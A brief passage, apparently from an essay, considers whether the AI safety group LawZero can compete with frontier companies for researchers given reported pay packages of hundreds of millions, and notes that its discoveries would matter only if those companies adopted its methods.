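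She should also ask whether LawZero can compete. Curi reports that companies have offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so $200 million might not be enough to hire even one of them. LawZero could still make an important discovery cheaply, as small research groups sometimes do. For that discovery to matter, the frontier companies would have to adopt LawZero's methods, which might slow them down, and they'd be more likely to do so if some of the people who care most about safety still worked there.
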